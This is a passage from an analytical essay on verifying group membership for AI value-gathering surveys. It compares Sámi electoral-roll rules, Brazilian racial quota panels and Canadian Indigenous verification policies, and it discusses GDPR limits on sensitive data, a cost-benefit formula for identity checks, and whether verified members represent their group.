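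The court had some excuse, because its 2011 decision relied on the UN's racial discrimination committee, which had told Finland in 2009 that its approach to deciding who was Sámi was "too restrictive". In 2012, the same committee complained that the court had given too little weight to the Sámi people's right to determine their own membership. A state that gives more weight to self-identification can therefore face criticism for it, even from the body that had called its earlier approach too restrictive.

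The effect of the 93 new voters is hard to measure. Sanila-Aikio estimated that at least two members, about a tenth of the parliament, owed their seats to the changes in the roll, but conceded that this was speculative because ballots are secret. Olivier de Frouville, a member of the UN Human Rights Committee, wrote separately about two alarming allegations. One was that relying on self-identification could open the roll to 512,000 people whom the Sámi Parliament does not recognise. If 1% of them joined, they would number about half as many as all the Sámi in Finland. The other, which Finland had not disputed, was that anti-Sámi organisations were helping non-Sámi people apply because of the economic interests at stake.

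If the second allegation is true, it is a rare example of people organising to join a group so they could change what it says. Paid surveys have produced almost no evidence of this. But it would be unfair to call everyone the court admitted an impostor. Someone devoted to Sámi culture may sincerely believe they belong, in which case the dispute is about the membership rule rather than the person's honesty.

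The election committee, by contrast, wrongly left people off the roll for the 2023 election even though the court had ordered it to include them. ArcticToday's *Sámi Parliament in Finland prepares for repeat election* puts the number at 65. In March 2024 the court found that these omissions had affected the outcome, annulled the result and ordered a new election.

The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026) describes the omissions as unlawful but notes in mitigation that the officials had relied on recommendations from international human rights bodies, and that the court itself had changed its reading of the law after the UN Committee's decision. The reprimands were for failing to supply documents to the investigation, not for the omissions themselves. Still, people with a legal right to vote lost it because officials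 thought they didn't belong. The Saami Council's *Finland renews human rights violations* takes the opposite view, arguing that the criteria for any Sámi electoral roll are an internal matter for the Sámi.

### Finland's new rule

In June 2025, Finland's parliament changed the law by 150 votes to 27. The new act, which Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's statute book, published as *Laki saamelaiskäräjistä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025), still requires voters to consider themselves Sámi. They must also meet one of two conditions:

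1. They learned Sámi as their first language, or at least one parent, grandparent or great-grandparent did.
2. At least one parent has been on the roll as a voter in an election held in 2027 or later.

The old condition about Lapp ancestors is gone. The Barents Observer (2024) describes the extension to great-grandparents as a compromise for removing it. The date in the second condition stops people whom the court admitted in 2015 from passing the vote to their children through that admission alone.

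The election committee still decides on applications first. It has seven members, including at least one from each of the four areas of the Sámi homeland, and must include experts in the Sámi languages. Rejected applicants can ask the committee to reconsider, then appeal to a new appeals board. The government appoints the board's four members on the Sámi Parliament's proposal. Two of them must be qualified to serve as judges, and members and employees of the Sámi Parliament cannot serve on the board. The Supreme Administrative Court hears further appeals only if it grants permission.

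The community has only limited power over the rule. International IDEA's *Finland* (2025) describes the criteria as set by the Sámi Parliament, which backed the proposal by 15 votes to 3 in 2022. But the Finnish parliament, whose electorate is overwhelmingly non-Sámi, had to pass them, and an earlier version that the Sámi Parliament supported failed there in 2015.

The Sámi Parliament (Saamelaiskäräjät in Finnish) requires applicants to provide documents that show the family relationship and the relevant person's mother tongue, according to *Hakemus merkitsemisestä vuoden 2027 saamelaiskäräjävaalien vaaliluetteloon* (2026). The form has spaces for the names, birth dates and first languages of parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, and questions about the applicant's spouse and children. New applicants had until 30 September 2026 to apply. The committee is re-examining everyone on the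 2024 roll without requiring new applications, so people whom the court admitted will stay on the roll only if they meet the new conditions. The committee must confirm the roll by the end of December 2026, and voting in the next election ends on 3 October 2027.

The test will still make mistakes. It can admit someone with one Sámi-speaking great-grandparent out of eight, whatever their ties to Sámi life today, while excluding someone whose family gave up the language a generation earlier, perhaps because of pressure to assimilate. The Parliamentary Ombudsman suggested that the Ministry of Justice consider examining the rights and culture of two smaller groups, the Forest Sámi and the Inari Sámi. In May 2026, Suomen alkuperäisten saamelaisten yhteistyöjärjestö, an association that says it represents Finland's original Sámi, complained in its *Lausunto* (2026) that the Sámi Parliament's elections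 depart from normal practice and should follow internationally recognised standards.

Checking who belongs also reduces applicants' privacy. For ten working days, anyone may inspect the roll and the papers used to draw it up, though not copy them. Outside that period, papers that reveal someone's ethnic origin are secret. Public inspection makes false claims easier to spot, but it also lets neighbours and relatives read about an applicant's family.

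Norway's family test is much like Finland's, and the two countries differ mostly in that Norway requires less proof. NewsInEnglish.no reports that 16,958 adults had registered before the 2017 election for Norway's Sámi parliament. They declared that they considered themselves Sámi and that they either spoke Sámi at home or had a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent whose first language was Sámi.

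### Brazil's panels

Brazil reserves places for black and brown people at federal universities and in the federal civil service. Its laws of 2012 and 2014 relied on candidates to declare their own race, using the census categories. Under these laws, unlike in the census, a false declaration could win someone a place at medical school or a permanent job. In 2020, the University of Brasília expelled 15 students for quota fraud.

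Many institutions therefore set up panels to review the declarations. Brazil's Supreme Court accepted such panels in 2017, provided they respected candidates' dignity and right to defend themselves. Federal rules issued in 2018 for civil service jobs required a panel of five people of varied gender and colour. The panel considers only the candidate's physical appearance, so family photographs and black grandparents don't count. If the panel has reasonable doubt, the candidate's own declaration stands, and a rejected candidate can appeal to a different panel.

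The test follows from the purpose of the quotas. Supporters argue that racism in Brazil depends more on how people look than on their ancestry, so the places should go to those whom others see and treat as black. A light-skinned candidate with a black grandmother may sincerely identify as black and still not be someone the quota is meant for.

Judgments based on appearance are also subjective. In 2007, when the University of Brasília judged candidates from photographs, it accepted one identical twin as black and rejected the other. It reversed the decision after a public outcry and later replaced the photographs with interviews. In 2024, judges ordered the University of São Paulo to admit students whose declarations its panel had rejected after reviewing photographs and holding brief video calls.

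Brazil has kept its panels despite these errors. A June 2025 law raised the share of reserved federal jobs from 20% to 30% and added Indigenous people and quilombolas (members of communities founded by people who escaped slavery) to the eligible groups. It also requires a further procedure to confirm candidates' declarations.

### Canadian universities

Canadian universities long took applicants at their word when they sought posts and scholarships meant for Indigenous people. That changed after several public scandals. In October 2021, the broadcaster CBC reported that it could find no Indigenous ancestors in the family tree of a leading professor of Indigenous health at the University of Saskatchewan. In 2022, the university adopted a policy drafted under Indigenous leadership. It requires applicants for Indigenous posts and awards to verify their membership or citizenship, usually with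 documents, and gives an Indigenous-led committee a role in overseeing the process.

Documents are harder to invent than a family story, but they contain the mistakes of whoever issued them. Until 1985, Canada's Indian Act took legal status away from Indigenous women who married men without status. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost the right to live on her reserve after such a marriage, and the UN Human Rights Committee ruled in her favour in 1981. From the 1950s to the 1980s, child welfare agencies placed thousands of Indigenous children with non-Indigenous families. Some grew up without papers or contact with a community that could vouch for them.

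Communities can disagree about membership too. In 2003, Canada's Supreme Court set out a test for who can claim the constitutional rights of the Métis, a people with both Indigenous and European roots. Claimants must identify as Métis, have an ancestral connection to a historic Métis community, and be accepted by its modern successor. The test doesn't settle which organisation represents the community. Some Métis organisations dispute each other's members, so a university that accepts membership cards from one but not another is taking a side.

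Each Canadian university sets its own policy on claims of group membership. Stricter policies will probably catch more false claims but also turn away some people whom earlier government policies cut off from their communities.

### Four ways to establish membership

A developer who gathers values could borrow from any of these systems. The table compares unchecked self-identification with three alternatives. In the second, a community organisation confirms who belongs and the developer runs the survey. In the last, the organisation also recruits participants and runs the survey itself.

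| Method | Fraud | Genuine members it excludes | Privacy | Acceptance by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked self-identification | Anyone can claim membership | Almost none | The developer learns only the person's answer | Often good for personal identities, poor where a people claims the right to decide |
| Confirmation by the community | Hard for strangers, easier for friends of those in charge | Dissenters and people who have lost touch | The organisation learns who took part | Good if members trust the organisation |
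| Documents | Hard, unless an official is corrupt | People without papers, or with wrong ones | Someone sees names and often family details | Poor if the state issued the documents against the group's wishes |
| Panel run by the group | Hard for strangers, but the organisers could invent answers | People whom the organisers don't know or don't want | The developer need never learn any names | Probably the best, unless rival organisations object |

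Brazilian panels are hard to place in the table because strangers judge whether the candidate belongs to the group. This makes sense when the purpose is to help people whom strangers discriminate against. But asking people to show their faces to five judges before a 20-minute survey about chatbots would be excessive, and many would refuse.

A group could run its own panel. The developer would pay an association of, say, deaf people to list members who are willing to take part. The association would check membership in its own way and keep the evidence. Someone independent would then draw 200 names at random from the list, and the developer would receive only their answers. If the list had several thousand names, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about seven percentage points.

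The random draw stops the association from hand-picking 200 people who will say what it wants, but the association can still influence who gets onto the list and could keep dissenters off it. To guard against this, the developer could compare the panel's answers with those of people who say in an ordinary survey that they are deaf. If the two differ widely, either impostors have distorted the survey or the association has distorted the panel. The developer can't tell which from the comparison alone, but has a reason to investigate before training a model on either set of answers.

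Another safeguard could be a small independent board, like Finland's, that hears appeals from rejected applicants for several surveys at once. Neither the developer nor the association should make the final decision, since the developer wants to fill places and the association may hold grudges. The Finnish board has two lawyers and two experts, and its members need not be Sámi voters.

Some groups have no organisation that most members would trust to decide who belongs. Conservatives have no central membership register, for example, and many gay people belong to no association. For such groups, self-identification will usually remain the best method, and a developer can at most compare the answers people give at different times.

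Checking identity claims from only some groups can be unfair. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination has warned that states which use different criteria for different ethnic or Indigenous groups may treat them unequally. A developer who asks Indigenous participants for proof but takes everyone else's word would further burden people who have already had to prove their identity to governments. The developer could reduce this unfairness by letting each group choose its own method of checking and by paying people for the time it takes.

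### European law on sensitive traits

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing some kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Many of the traits that matter most in pluralistic alignment are on this list.

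The most obvious exception for a survey is explicit consent. The developer must tell people why it wants the data, and they can withdraw consent later. Another exception covers scientific research under certain safeguards, but it requires a basis in EU or national law. A company training a commercial product may struggle to use it.

The GDPR's rules on sensitive data apply whether or not the developer checks a participant's answer. If a participant ticks "Roma" on a form that also holds their email address, the developer already has sensitive data. Checking the answer usually means collecting more personal data, because the proof may contain the person's name, address and family history. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary, so a developer who only needs to know that someone belongs to a group should avoid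 keeping a copy of the proof.

Evidence about family can also reveal the ethnicity of relatives who never agreed to take part. An applicant who proves that her mother's first language was Sámi discloses something about her mother, and probably about her siblings, and her own consent does not cover them.

When a group's association runs the panel, the developer holds less data, but the association becomes responsible for the data the panel collects. A GDPR exception lets non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim process data about their members as part of their normal work. They need the members' consent to pass that data to outsiders. A church could rely on this exception to keep its membership list, but an ethnic association might not qualify and would probably have to ask for explicit consent.

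Attribute credentials, which prove one fact about a person without revealing their name, would help with some traits. But even a "yes" to whether someone is Jewish is sensitive if the developer can link it to that person. If the developer can't link the answers to anyone, the GDPR no longer applies to those answers, but the developer also can't remove the answers of someone it later finds to be an impostor.

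### Should stricter checks follow from higher stakes?

The proof required for membership should probably depend partly on what membership confers. Nobody needs a birth certificate to tick a box in an opinion poll, but a seat in a parliament might justify asking for one. However, when membership brings power, admitting an outsider does more harm, and so does turning away someone who belongs.

As in the screening formula, let s be the share of claimants who are impostors, t the share of impostors a check catches and w the share of genuine members it wrongly removes. If admitting an impostor does harm H and excluding a genuine member does harm E, the check does more good than harm when

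s × t × H > (1 − s) × w × E

If both errors are equally bad, this becomes

s > w / (t + w)

A check that catches 80% of impostors and wrongly removes 10% of genuine members is worthwhile only if more than about 11% of claimants are impostors. With 1,000 claimants and 50 impostors, it would remove 40 impostors and 95 genuine members. With 400 impostors, it would remove 320 impostors and 60 genuine members.

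Doubling both H and E changes nothing in the formula. Higher stakes justify a check mainly because they raise s by attracting more impostors, as Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found in their paid study for women. High stakes also make it worth paying for a better check. If careful interviews and appeals cut wrongful removals from 10% to 2%, the check becomes worthwhile once impostors exceed about 2.4% of claimants.

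Excluding genuine members and admitting impostors aren't always equally harmful. If a developer only wants an accurate average, losing a few genuine members at random does little damage, while impostors who all push the average in the same direction can do a lot. But checks tend to remove people with unusual family histories or weak ties to the group, whose views may differ from those of other members. Being doubted also harms people, even if the average barely changes.

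The right check depends on how the developer uses the answers. Collective Constitutional AI combined votes without regard to declared identity, so there was little reason to verify it beyond balancing the sample. False claims matter more if developers weight answers by group, but they can at least ask about identity in an earlier survey, before anyone knows which answer will bring an invitation. European law limits how vague developers can be about their reasons for asking. The case for a group-run panel is strongest when a small group gets its own model or can block a principle for everyone, as it can under MaxMin-RLHF or group-aware consensus.

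Developers can also limit how much influence self-declared members have, instead of demanding stronger proof of membership. For instance, they could cap the weight of any one person or refuse to let a group of 12 self-declared members veto anything. This protects the result without asking anyone for documents, but it restricts genuine members as much as impostors. For a small group with good reason to want a veto, proving membership may be less of a burden than going without the veto.

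### Genuine members who don't speak for their group

A critic could object that verifying membership misses the point, because even a genuine member has no authority to speak for the others. Confirming that 200 people are Sámi doesn't make them representatives of the Sámi people. They might be unusually young or fluent in English, or have more time for surveys than most.

Part of the objection is about sampling. If a developer wants to know how opinion is distributed within a group, no single participant has to speak for the group, just as no respondent in an opinion poll speaks for the country. But the sample has to resemble the group. Checking membership does not ensure this, because a developer could confirm every participant's identity and still hear only from people who live in cities.

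Developers also need to report disagreement within the group. Members of the Sámi Parliament split 15 to 3, with one abstention, over the reform of their electoral roll, a question of who counts as Sámi. A chatbot trained on the majority's answer would leave out the view of the other three. Averaging can hide minorities within a minority group as it does within a country, so a developer should publish the spread of answers as well as the most common one.

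The other part of the objection is about authority, and a better sample can't answer it. Some questions, such as whether a chatbot may reproduce a people's sacred songs, call for a decision by the group. If 70% of a random sample say yes, the developer has learned what individuals think, but the people as a whole has not agreed to anything. Finland's authorities must negotiate with the Sámi Parliament to seek its agreement or consent, and a poll of Sámi citizens would not replace those negotiations.

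An elected body may be out of touch with its voters, and its authority depends on an electoral roll, so someone must still decide who belongs. The Parliament of Finland tried to narrow that question by specifying that the new rule covers who can vote in Sámi elections, not who is Sámi in general. Developers could likewise tell a rejected applicant that a particular panel has not counted them as a member of the group, without claiming to know whether they belong to it.
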